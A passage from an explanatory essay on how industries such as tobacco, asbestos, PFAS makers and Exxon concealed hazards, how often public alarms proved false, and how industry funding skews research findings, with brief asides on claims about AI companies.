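Under programs called Special Projects and Special Accounts, company lawyers picked studies likely to produce favorable results or useful witnesses. The companies then cited the findings without mentioning that they had paid for them. When secondhand smoke became an issue, the companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research in a way intended to "hide" their involvement, according to one document. The D.C. Circuit noted that the companies worked through outside bodies partly because they feared that their own research on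 secondhand smoke would go against them.

### Fisher's gene

Some scientists had their own reasons to doubt that smoking caused lung cancer. The most eminent was Ronald Fisher, who had invented many of the statistical methods that medical researchers used. In 1957 and 1958, Fisher pointed out that people choose whether to smoke, so smokers may differ from non-smokers in other ways. For example, a gene might make some people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smokers would then have more lung cancer even if cigarettes did no harm, and quitting would not lower their risk.

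Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking. In German data on male twins, 24% of identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of fraternal pairs. Fisher also pointed out that in Doll and Hill's 1950 interviews, lung cancer patients reported inhaling slightly less often than other smokers. This was awkward for anyone who blamed the smoke, though genes did not obviously explain it either.

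Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British industry's research body. But he made an argument that other statisticians could check, rather than just vouching for cigarettes.

### Cornfield's answer

The best-known reply came from Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the U.S. National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), they argued that the extra risk among smokers was too large for a hidden common cause to explain. They illustrated this with an imaginary "hormone X", but the same reasoning applies to a gene.

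If smokers get lung cancer at 9 times the rate of non-smokers, and a gene rather than smoking explains the whole difference, then the gene must be at least 9 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

To prove it, let carriers of the gene get lung cancer at rate *a* and everyone else at a lower rate *b*. Let *s* be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *n* the share of non-smokers who do. Because smoking itself does nothing, each group's risk is an average of the two rates:

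Smokers' risk: *S* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Non-smokers' risk: *N* = *na* + (1 − *n*)*b*

Smokers have the higher risk, and the gene is the only reason, so *s* must be larger than *n*. Now multiply the first equation by *n* and the second by *s*, and subtract. The terms containing *a* cancel, leaving:

*nS* − *sN* = *b*(*n* − *s*)

The right-hand side is zero or negative, because *n* is smaller than *s* and *b* cannot be negative. So *nS* is no larger than *sN*, and *S*/*N* is no larger than *s*/*n*. If the risk ratio *S*/*N* is 9, then *s*/*n* is at least 9.

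If 12% of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 108% of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible. No gene carried by more than one in nine non-smokers could account for the difference.

A rarer gene could account for smokers' ninefold risk if 5% of non-smokers and 45% of smokers carried it, but only if people without the gene never got lung cancer. If carriers instead had 20 times the risk of other people, an enormous effect for one gene, the same carrier rates would give smokers only about 4.9 times the risk of non-smokers.

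*Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) gives a second condition, that the gene must also multiply the risk of lung cancer at least 9 times. This follows because smokers' average risk cannot exceed *a* and non-smokers' cannot fall below *b*. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele showed that barely meeting both conditions is not enough. If the gene's link with smoking and its effect on cancer were equally strong, each would need to be a ratio of about 17.5.

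Cornfield's inequality shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, but not whether one exists. Fisher had shown only that genes might have some influence on smoking, which was far too little to explain the link. But a stubborn defender of cigarettes could still have proposed a rare gene with a very large effect.

Fisher's genetic hypothesis is implausible because lung cancer became far more common within a few decades, after smoking spread, and a population's genes do not change that fast. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this history led scientists to reject the hypothesis in the 1950s. Leppälä gives more of the credit to Cornfield, saying that his 1959 paper dealt Fisher's idea a "deathblow". Cornfield's paper also discussed the rise in lung cancer, so the two accounts differ little.

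A more direct test compares identical twins, who share their genes, when only one smokes. Researchers found more lung cancer among the twins who smoked, but not until 1996, much too late to affect the argument. Geneticists have also found variants on chromosome 15 associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was right that such genes might exist, but each copy of these variants raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%.

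The scientific dispute was largely over by 1964, when a committee appointed by the Surgeon General concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the committee's evidence, including seven prospective studies in which smokers, taken together, died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers. The committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no increase among tobacco workers. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and did not know which of its workers smoked.

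### What the companies wrote in private

The companies went on saying in public that the question was open. Their internal documents from the same years read very differently.

In November 1961, Philip Morris's research director, Helmut Wakeham, told colleagues that the laboratory had confirmed at least trace amounts of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. The journalist Richard Kluger writes in his history of the industry that Wakeham also suggested research on changing the product in response. Wakeham acted responsibly, but Philip Morris did not tell its customers about his concern.

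Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo in July 1963 to prepare the company for the Surgeon General's report. According to PBS, he thought it highly likely that the report would show that cigarettes cause cancer. He also wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

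The most famous document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for putting arguments about health into cigarette advertisements. It contains the line "Doubt is our product". As quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the memo describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease in the public's mind, and as a means of "establishing a controversy". Once there was a controversy, the company could put across "the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may have believed that those facts favored cigarettes, which makes the memo a little less damning than the slogan. Still, the writer proposed spreading doubt because it would help sell cigarettes, whatever the strength of the evidence.

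A 1972 memo suggests that the industry encouraged doubt deliberately. Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity body, wrote to its president that the industry's strategy for nearly 20 years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". According to another Institute document, a court might find that the industry was making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". A senior Philip Morris executive later said the aim had been to give smokers "a psychological crutch" and a reason to keep smoking.

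The gap was especially wide for "light" cigarettes. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, the companies knew that these cigarettes did not deliver the low levels of tar and nicotine they advertised. Smokers who wanted their usual nicotine took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in more tar. According to the D.C. Circuit, there was evidence that for some time the companies understood this better than health officials did, while marketing the brands to people who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting.

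### What the court found in 2006

The U.S. government sued nine manufacturers and two industry bodies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law, which applies to groups that repeatedly commit crimes such as fraud. The trial lasted nine months. The judge heard 84 witnesses in person, read written testimony from 162, and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits.

Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and is addictive, that secondhand smoke is harmful, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, and that they marketed cigarettes to young people. She also found that they had misrepresented light cigarettes and suppressed research and documents. But she found no proof of the government's allegation that they had deliberately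 held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

She also accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, yet she dated the deception from the 1950s. These findings are consistent, because a company can deceive people before a question is settled if it tells them there is no link while its own staff are writing that there is one.

Proving fraud took more than showing that a company's advertisements contradicted its internal documents, because the people who wrote the advertisements might not have known what its scientists knew. Kessler called this defense "absurd". Most of the false statements came from chief executives, vice presidents and heads of research, who could reasonably be expected to know what their companies had found. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit doubted that a court could establish a company's intent by adding together what different employees knew.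 But it upheld the ruling because the evidence supported the conclusion that senior executives themselves knew their statements were false.

The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in May 2009. It ordered Kessler to dismiss the two industry bodies, which had already dissolved, and sent back four issues about the scope of her orders. The companies' lawyer told the judges that the companies had not challenged any of her findings of fact. The court therefore did not re-examine the evidence for each finding, but the companies had a strong incentive to attack any weak finding and chose to argue about the law instead. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

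The companies escaped the largest penalties because the appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law did not let the government take their past profits. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette marketing and ordered the companies to publish corrections. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, appeals and delays held up the corrections until 2017 and 2018.

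### How the documents became public

For 40 years outsiders could suspect that the companies knew more than they said, but could rarely prove it. In 1994 someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the first set of studies based on these documents and on others from Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company.

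Lawsuits brought out far more internal files. States sued the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and their lawyers could demand company documents. In the 1998 settlement with 46 states, the companies agreed to close their joint research bodies and publish online the documents released in litigation. Kessler later ordered them to keep public archives, and anyone can now search millions of these documents.

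The archive is biased. Lawyers searching millions of pages naturally pick out the worst sentences, and a careless memo from a junior employee may not represent company policy. A trial partly corrects for this because the defendants can supply the context. The companies had also destroyed some of their records, which may bias the archive in their favor. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* reports that 11 Philip Morris executives and officers broke a court order to preserve documents, and that the court fined the company $2.75 million.

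The evidence against the cigarette companies is unusually strong. Independent researchers established the hazard, dated memos show what senior people at the companies thought about it, and a judge heard the companies' defense. For leaded gasoline, by contrast, historians still have to guess what Ethyl's chemists knew. Without a leak or a lawsuit, outsiders cannot tell whether another industry's files are incriminating.

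### The tobacco strategy

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway called this method the "tobacco strategy" in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes it as a playbook that others later adopted. A company using it says that the matter is important and unresolved, rather than that its product is safe beyond question. It pays for research that is unlikely to resolve the matter, publicizes the scientists who disagree, and argues that nobody should act until there is proof. Because complete proof would never come, as Korteweg pointed out, the company can keep asking for it however strong the evidence becomes.

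Claiming scientific uncertainty can help a company even after the science has gone against it. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), Stanford historian Robert Proctor described the industry's later courtroom defense. After telling smokers for decades that there was no proof of harm, the companies argued that "everyone knew but no one had proof", so a smoker who developed lung cancer had only himself to blame.

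Scientists also routinely say that evidence is uncertain, and a company's critics can avoid answering a fair objection by calling it an industry tactic. Fisher took the industry's money, but he named a specific alternative cause, so Cornfield could work out what would have to be true for that cause to explain the data. The industry's research committee had the money to test whether cigarettes caused cancer but spent most of it on other things.

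## How typical are these cases, and how often were the warnings wrong?

Historians know so much about cigarettes and leaded gasoline because both killed people, and the deaths led to lawsuits and investigations that made some of the companies' files public. A company that correctly called its product safe seldom has to open its files, and few people would read them if it did. Judging industry's honesty by its famous scandals therefore means looking only at reassurances that proved false.

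Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues from tobacco and similar cases that AI companies are also misleading the public, and sees "no reason to assume the AI industry is different". Guest refers readers to *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume work by the European Environment Agency. But every case study in the first volume (2001) concerns a hazard that people warned about and nobody acted on in time.

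Yudkowsky and Soares also use leaded gasoline as a precedent in their book on superintelligence. The Guardian's reviewer (*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, 2025) objected that history is also full of failed predictions of catastrophe, from Malthus's warnings about overpopulation to the Year 2000 computer bug. Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer did not think these failures settled the matter, because a person can be wrong about doom repeatedly and still be right the next time.

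### Choosing cases before knowing how they end

To get a fair sample, a researcher would have to choose cases without knowing how they turned out. The researcher could list every product that critics publicly accused of harm in some decade, wait a generation, find out which were harmful, and compare what the makers of harmful and harmless products had said. This would also require internal files from both groups, since makers of harmless products may also have hidden their worries and paid for friendly research. Even this list would leave out products that companies quietly dropped after privately discovering a hazard.

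Allan Mazur, a professor at Syracuse University, checked how often public warnings had been right. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in 1977. Using another generation of research, he judged that 18 of the alarms were valid and 13 were not.

The choice of cases strongly affects how often makers' denials appear wrong. If makers had denied the danger in all 31 cases, they would have been right in 13 of them (42%). A historian who studied only the 18 valid alarms would find that the denials were wrong every time.

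Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Heavily publicized warnings were no more or less likely to be true. These are only tendencies, and Resources gives the example of Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer and citizen rather than from a research institution. Mazur's sample is also biased, because a hazard had to reach the newspapers to get on Lawless's list, which excluded any hazard that only the manufacturer knew about.

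### Asbestos, PFAS and Exxon

More scandals can't correct this bias, but they do show that the lead and tobacco companies' behavior was not peculiar to two industries.

Asbestos fibers scar the lungs and cause cancer. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at a competitor, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The two companies and several others then paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on condition that they could approve what it published. In 1943 the laboratory's director privately reported lung tumors in most of a small group of mice that had inhaled asbestos, but he wanted to do further tests before drawing conclusions. The laboratory published its asbestos research in 1951, after the sponsors had made it remove the references to cancer.

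Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concluded that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers had systematically gathered and then suppressed evidence that asbestos caused cancer, and that hundreds of thousands of people died. The argument is now about chrysotile, the type of asbestos still sold in some countries. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* accuses the industry of using consultants to cast doubt on the harm and of promoting an unrealistic idea of "safe use".

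PFAS are a large family of chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in the environment. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon, and 3M used others in its Scotchgard fabric treatment. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 internal industry documents dated 1961 to 2006. By 1970 the industry knew that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1980, 3M's medical director publicly reported that the company's workers had the chemicals in their blood but that this had caused no ill effects. In 1991, DuPont was still telling the public that it knew of no harm to people at the levels it had detected.

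In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of breaking the law by not reporting what it knew about PFOA. DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million in environmental projects. The total was less than 2% of the $1 billion a year it was earning from products that depended on the chemical.

Gaber and colleagues say that the industry knew PFAS were toxic forty years before the public health community did. This seems too strong, because journals had carried animal studies showing liver damage and tumors since the 1980s. Gaber's team counts the forty years up to 2011, when a scientific panel set up under a DuPont legal settlement began to link PFOA to diseases in people, including kidney and testicular cancer. The documents they studied came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first successfully sued DuPont over PFAS, so they are not a random sample. The team did report results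 that went against their expectations. They searched for six tactics known from other industries and found no evidence in these files of two: paying for favorable research and promoting it directly to officials and the public.

PFAS makers may have done more damage by not looking closely at the risks. 3M's researchers had found PFOA and a related chemical in fish by the 1970s. A later review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, calls it remarkable that such discoveries led the companies to do so little in-depth study of the risks.

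The oil company Exxon, by contrast, did study the hazard. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) measured how good its research was. The researchers found 16 projections of future temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. The company's scientists produced 12 with models they built or ran themselves, often with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

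The team used two measures to compare each projection with the warming that followed: the rise in temperature per decade, and the rise for a given amount of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases. The second measure avoids penalizing a model for a wrong guess about future emissions. A projection passed if it differed from the observations by no more than the margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed on the first measure and 12 on the second. Several projections came from the same graph but assumed different emissions. If each graph or table counts only once, the results are 10 of 12 and 9 of 12. The accuracy rate is between 63% and 83%, depending on the method.

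The company's scientists predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. The team also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no change in temperature. The company's projections averaged 67% and the outside ones averaged 69%.

| Subject | What the company's scientists found | What the company said in public |
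|---|---|---|
| Reliability of models | A 1982 projection implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450 | Chief executive Rex Tillerson said in 2015 that nobody really knew the difference, because "the models simply are not that good" |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Reports from 1979 to 1985 pointed to about 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company said that uncertainty still limited any judgment of the human role |
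| A coming ice age | A scientist told top managers in 1977 to expect unusual heat instead | A 2001 press release recalled that people had worried about global cooling in the 1970s |
| Size of the uncertainty | About 21% either way, which ruled out no warming at all | Chief executive Lee Raymond wrote in 2000 that science could not yet support "reasonable predictions" |

The last row of the table is better evidence that the company understated the risk than the accuracy figures, which attracted most of the attention. The company's own scientists had never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. A 1988 internal memo also recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The accuracy figures are weaker evidence because nobody in 1982 could have known that the projections would turn out to be accurate, and a company can honestly doubt a forecast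 that later comes true.

Exxon hid much less than the asbestos companies did. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read. The company denies misleading people. Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert help in lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in them. They disclose this in the paper, and other researchers can check their calculations against the published graphs.

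### Counting the false alarms

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). While preparing the first volume, the editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four books, including Mazur's.

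The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that has taken money from food, oil and tobacco companies, published another of the four books, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The book says that in some cases the people raising the alarm "knew or should have known" there was no risk. The Environmental Protection Agency used the same words about DuPont and PFOA.

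Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected hazard and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the hazard did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international scientific bodies, then on national reviews, and on journal articles where there were no reviews.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
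| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| Evidence uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, where they overlooked radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
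| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most damaging of the four genuine false alarms was swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Two congressmen suspected that vaccine manufacturers would make huge profits, but Congress approved the money with little debate. Officials stopped the program after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there had been 107 cases and six deaths. The congressmen were right to doubt the program, since the epidemic never came, but the virus's failure to spread had nothing to do with profits.

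In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not affect people the same way. American regulators also delayed approving food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for years after animal studies in the 1960s raised doubts about it. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to ruin much of the harvest again, but the disease did far less damage that year.

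Swine flu and corn blight are natural hazards, so no manufacturer was assuring the public that they were safe. That leaves only two genuine false alarms about industrial products.

The total is low in large part because the definition counts only false alarms that led a government to impose restrictions. This excludes the claim that vaccines cause autism, which most people would call a false alarm. Some of the other ten unregulated alarms were also false, but not all, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. The 32 uncertain cases, which include mobile phones and Teflon, may eventually prove to be real hazards or false alarms. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, while evidence of harm has grown for some of the chemicals used to make Teflon.

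Cox raised a different objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), when the count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that the three had called many risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The 2013 list gives this complaint some support, since it counts the flavoring MSG as a real risk although the U.S. Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner also leave the 1959 scare over herbicide on cranberries undecided, whereas *Resources* calls it a false alarm.

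Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false alarms are rare compared with hazards that governments ignored. Their method can't establish this, because they began with cases that critics of regulation had complained about. Their list therefore leaves out cigarettes, which nobody was still calling a false alarm, and any needless rule that no critic had noticed. The count shows that most of the critics' favorite examples were poor ones. Mazur's 13 out of 31 is a better guide to how often public alarms are wrong, although it is a small sample and rests on one person's judgment.

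### Cases that break the pattern

Some companies eventually stop resisting a warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, replied that this was unproven. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, much as Kehoe had promised about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier. It then opposed further limits for about a decade.

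DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported international limits on CFC production, a year before governments agreed on them in the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs completely.

The evidence had improved, but DuPont's commercial position had changed too. It was developing substitutes that would cost much more than CFCs, and customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, though they were not yet ready in 1986, so DuPont was taking some risk. By then it had both scientific and financial reasons to support a limit, which makes it hard to tell how much each mattered. A company's support for regulation can be as self-interested as its opposition,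 and some people suspect AI companies that ask for rules of the same motive.

Scientists have sometimes warned about their own work. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new way to combine genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The U.S. National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years because the feared organisms had not appeared.

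The biologists were delaying their own research, so their concern was probably sincere, though many also hoped to keep Congress from writing stricter rules. They overestimated the danger. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 request. The episode arguably meets Hansen and Tickner's definition of a genuine false alarm, but it is not among their 88 cases.

Consultants and software companies profited from alarm about the Year 2000 bug. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. These businesses warned of failures in banking, power and transport, and charged customers to find and repair the faulty code. Worldwide spending was estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

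Critics concluded that the industry had exaggerated the danger of the Y2K bug, since countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few problems. Defenders replied that the repairs had worked, and that countries that started late could use fixes others had already paid for. The vendors would have profited whether or not the repairs were needed, but the bug was real. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because its software got their ages wrong. The Guardian's reviewer was too quick to list the bug as a failed prediction, because when people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the outcome can look the same as a false alarm.

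### From past companies to new hazards

DuPont appears in three of these histories. It manufactured tetraethyl lead, gave up CFCs in 1988, and at that time was still keeping quiet about PFOA. DuPont expected to sell replacements for CFCs, whereas bad news about PFOA threatened a valuable business, and DuPont had much of the evidence to itself. Dividing companies into honest and dishonest ones cannot explain why the same company treated the two hazards differently. Lead, tobacco and asbestos companies also had a great deal to lose when they understated their risks. It is therefore reasonable to expect a company to understate a hazard if disclosing it would bring heavy losses, especially if outsiders cannot easily study the hazard. We do not know how many companies in that position do so, because nobody has collected the files of those that had nothing to hide.

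The record is a much weaker guide to whether a new product is dangerous. Mazur's cases were mid-century controversies that reached the American press, mostly over familiar kinds of hazard such as drugs, pesticides and pollution. His figures might suggest that a public alarm has slightly better than even odds of being right, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same odds for a technology that works differently or a harm on a different scale.

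Failed predictions of human extinction also provide little evidence about the size of the danger. Every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong, but nobody would be here to count one that had come true, so survivors would see only failures whether the danger had been small or large. A failed prediction can still count against the person who made it. Yudkowsky's deadline of 2010 for nanotechnology is a fair reason to be wary of his confidence about AI.

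## How much does industry money change research findings?

Researchers can look for industry influence without access to companies' private files by collecting the published studies on a question, sorting them by funder, and comparing the results. In several fields they have found that results differ by funder, though the size of this funding effect varies widely. The method only works when more than one funder is active, so it would have been little use for leaded gasoline in the 1940s, when Kehoe's laboratory dominated the research.

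### Counting studies by who paid

The most extreme result concerns tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles on passive smoking published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it. Of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful, 29 had an author who had taken tobacco industry money or participated in activities the industry sponsored. Barnes and Bero also looked at quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, but only the industry connection predicted a conclusion of no harm.

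They estimated the strength of this link as an odds ratio of 88.4, which is easy to misread. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller study.

*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) examined 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radio waves mobile phones give off and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels and mental performance. It recorded whether each article reported at least one statistically significant effect, meaning a result that would turn up less than 5% of the time if the radiation did nothing.

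| Who paid | Reported an effect | Reported none | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications industry only | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Public agencies or charities | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Industry together with others | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Article did not say | 17 | 5 | 3.4 |

Dividing the industry-funded studies' odds of 0.5 by the publicly or charitably funded studies' odds of 4.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.11, where 1 would mean that both groups reported effects equally often. The odds of reporting an effect were therefore nine times as high with public or charitable money. Studies with that funding were about two and a half times as likely to report an effect (82% versus 33%). The ratio of the odds is much larger than the ratio of the percentages because reported effects were common. The odds ratio is also imprecise because it compares only 23 studies, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.02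 to 0.78.

The same caution applies to the tobacco figure. If 10% of unaffiliated reviews had been reassuring, an odds ratio of 88.4 would mean that about 91% of affiliated reviews were. That is roughly nine times the share, which is still a very large difference.

Studies of bisphenol A (BPA) divided even more sharply by funding source. BPA is used to make hard plastic and the linings of food cans, and it mimics the hormone estrogen. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, found 115 animal studies of low doses, 94 of which reported significant effects. Vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, broke the total down by funder and found that 94 of the 104 government-funded studies reported effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

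Luck can't plausibly explain 11 out of 11. But vom Saal was a party to the dispute, which his own laboratory's findings in mice had started in 1997. His article was a reply to a plastics trade association and accused it of copying the tobacco industry's tactics.

Drug trials give the best idea of the usual size of the effect because there are so many of them. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers on trials of drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) reports that those papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. These are risk ratios, so if 60%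 of other trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored trials did.

The Cochrane reviewers could conclude much less about side effects, which are closer to the subject of hidden hazards. Only four papers had usable figures, and their combined result was compatible with sponsored trials being either less likely or much more likely than other trials to report reassuring findings on side effects.

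Industry-sponsored trials did not differ from other trials on the standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of them. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who relied on the usual quality checklist would therefore have missed the bias. One clue was that the conclusions of sponsored trials agreed with their own results less often than those of other trials.

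More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. Some of this may reflect good judgment rather than bias, since large trials are expensive and companies have good reason to save them for drugs that did well in earlier tests.

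*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fiber, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) and 7 of 11 independent ones (64%). The ratio of 1.26 is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results, but with only 11 independent trials, the review was too small to distinguish an effect of this size from chance.

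### How honest research can favor a sponsor

A sponsor can influence a study without anyone inventing data. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the Cochrane review, listed the points at which this can happen, from the framing of the question to the "spin" put on the conclusions.

A funder's first chance to influence findings is in choosing the question, and this influence is the hardest to object to. The tobacco research committee paid for many kinds of cancer research but largely avoided cigarettes. In the phone experiments, none of the 12 studies funded by industry alone tested attention, memory or other mental performance, compared with 8 of the 14 with mixed funding. Only 4 of the 12 definitely placed the antenna beside the ear, where people hold a phone, while 8 of the 11 publicly funded studies did. There may have been good reasons for this, since the industry's experiments typically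 exposed people for three hours, against 20 minutes in the public ones, and it is awkward to hold a phone to somebody's head for that long. Even so, the two groups of researchers were partly studying different things.

An insensitive test can also produce a reassuring result. Several studies that found no effect from BPA used the CD-SD rat, a common laboratory strain that barely responds to estrogen, even to powerful estrogenic drugs. Vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large effects from small exposures. II. The importance of positive controls*, explain how to catch this problem with a positive control, a group of animals given a substance already known to have the effect in question. If those animals don't react, the experiment has failed, and we can't conclude anything from it about the chemical under test.

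Some of the studies had no positive control. In a few others, the positive control had no effect, but the researchers still presented the result as evidence about BPA. A government advisory panel had said in 2001 that scientists should choose animals for their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity". Familiarity could well explain the choice of rat, since toxicologists had used it for decades, but the manufacturers benefited whatever the reason.

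A drug trial can measure everything accurately and still mislead doctors if it compares the new drug with a weak alternative. A new drug will look better against a placebo, or against too low a dose of a rival drug, than against the best available treatment.

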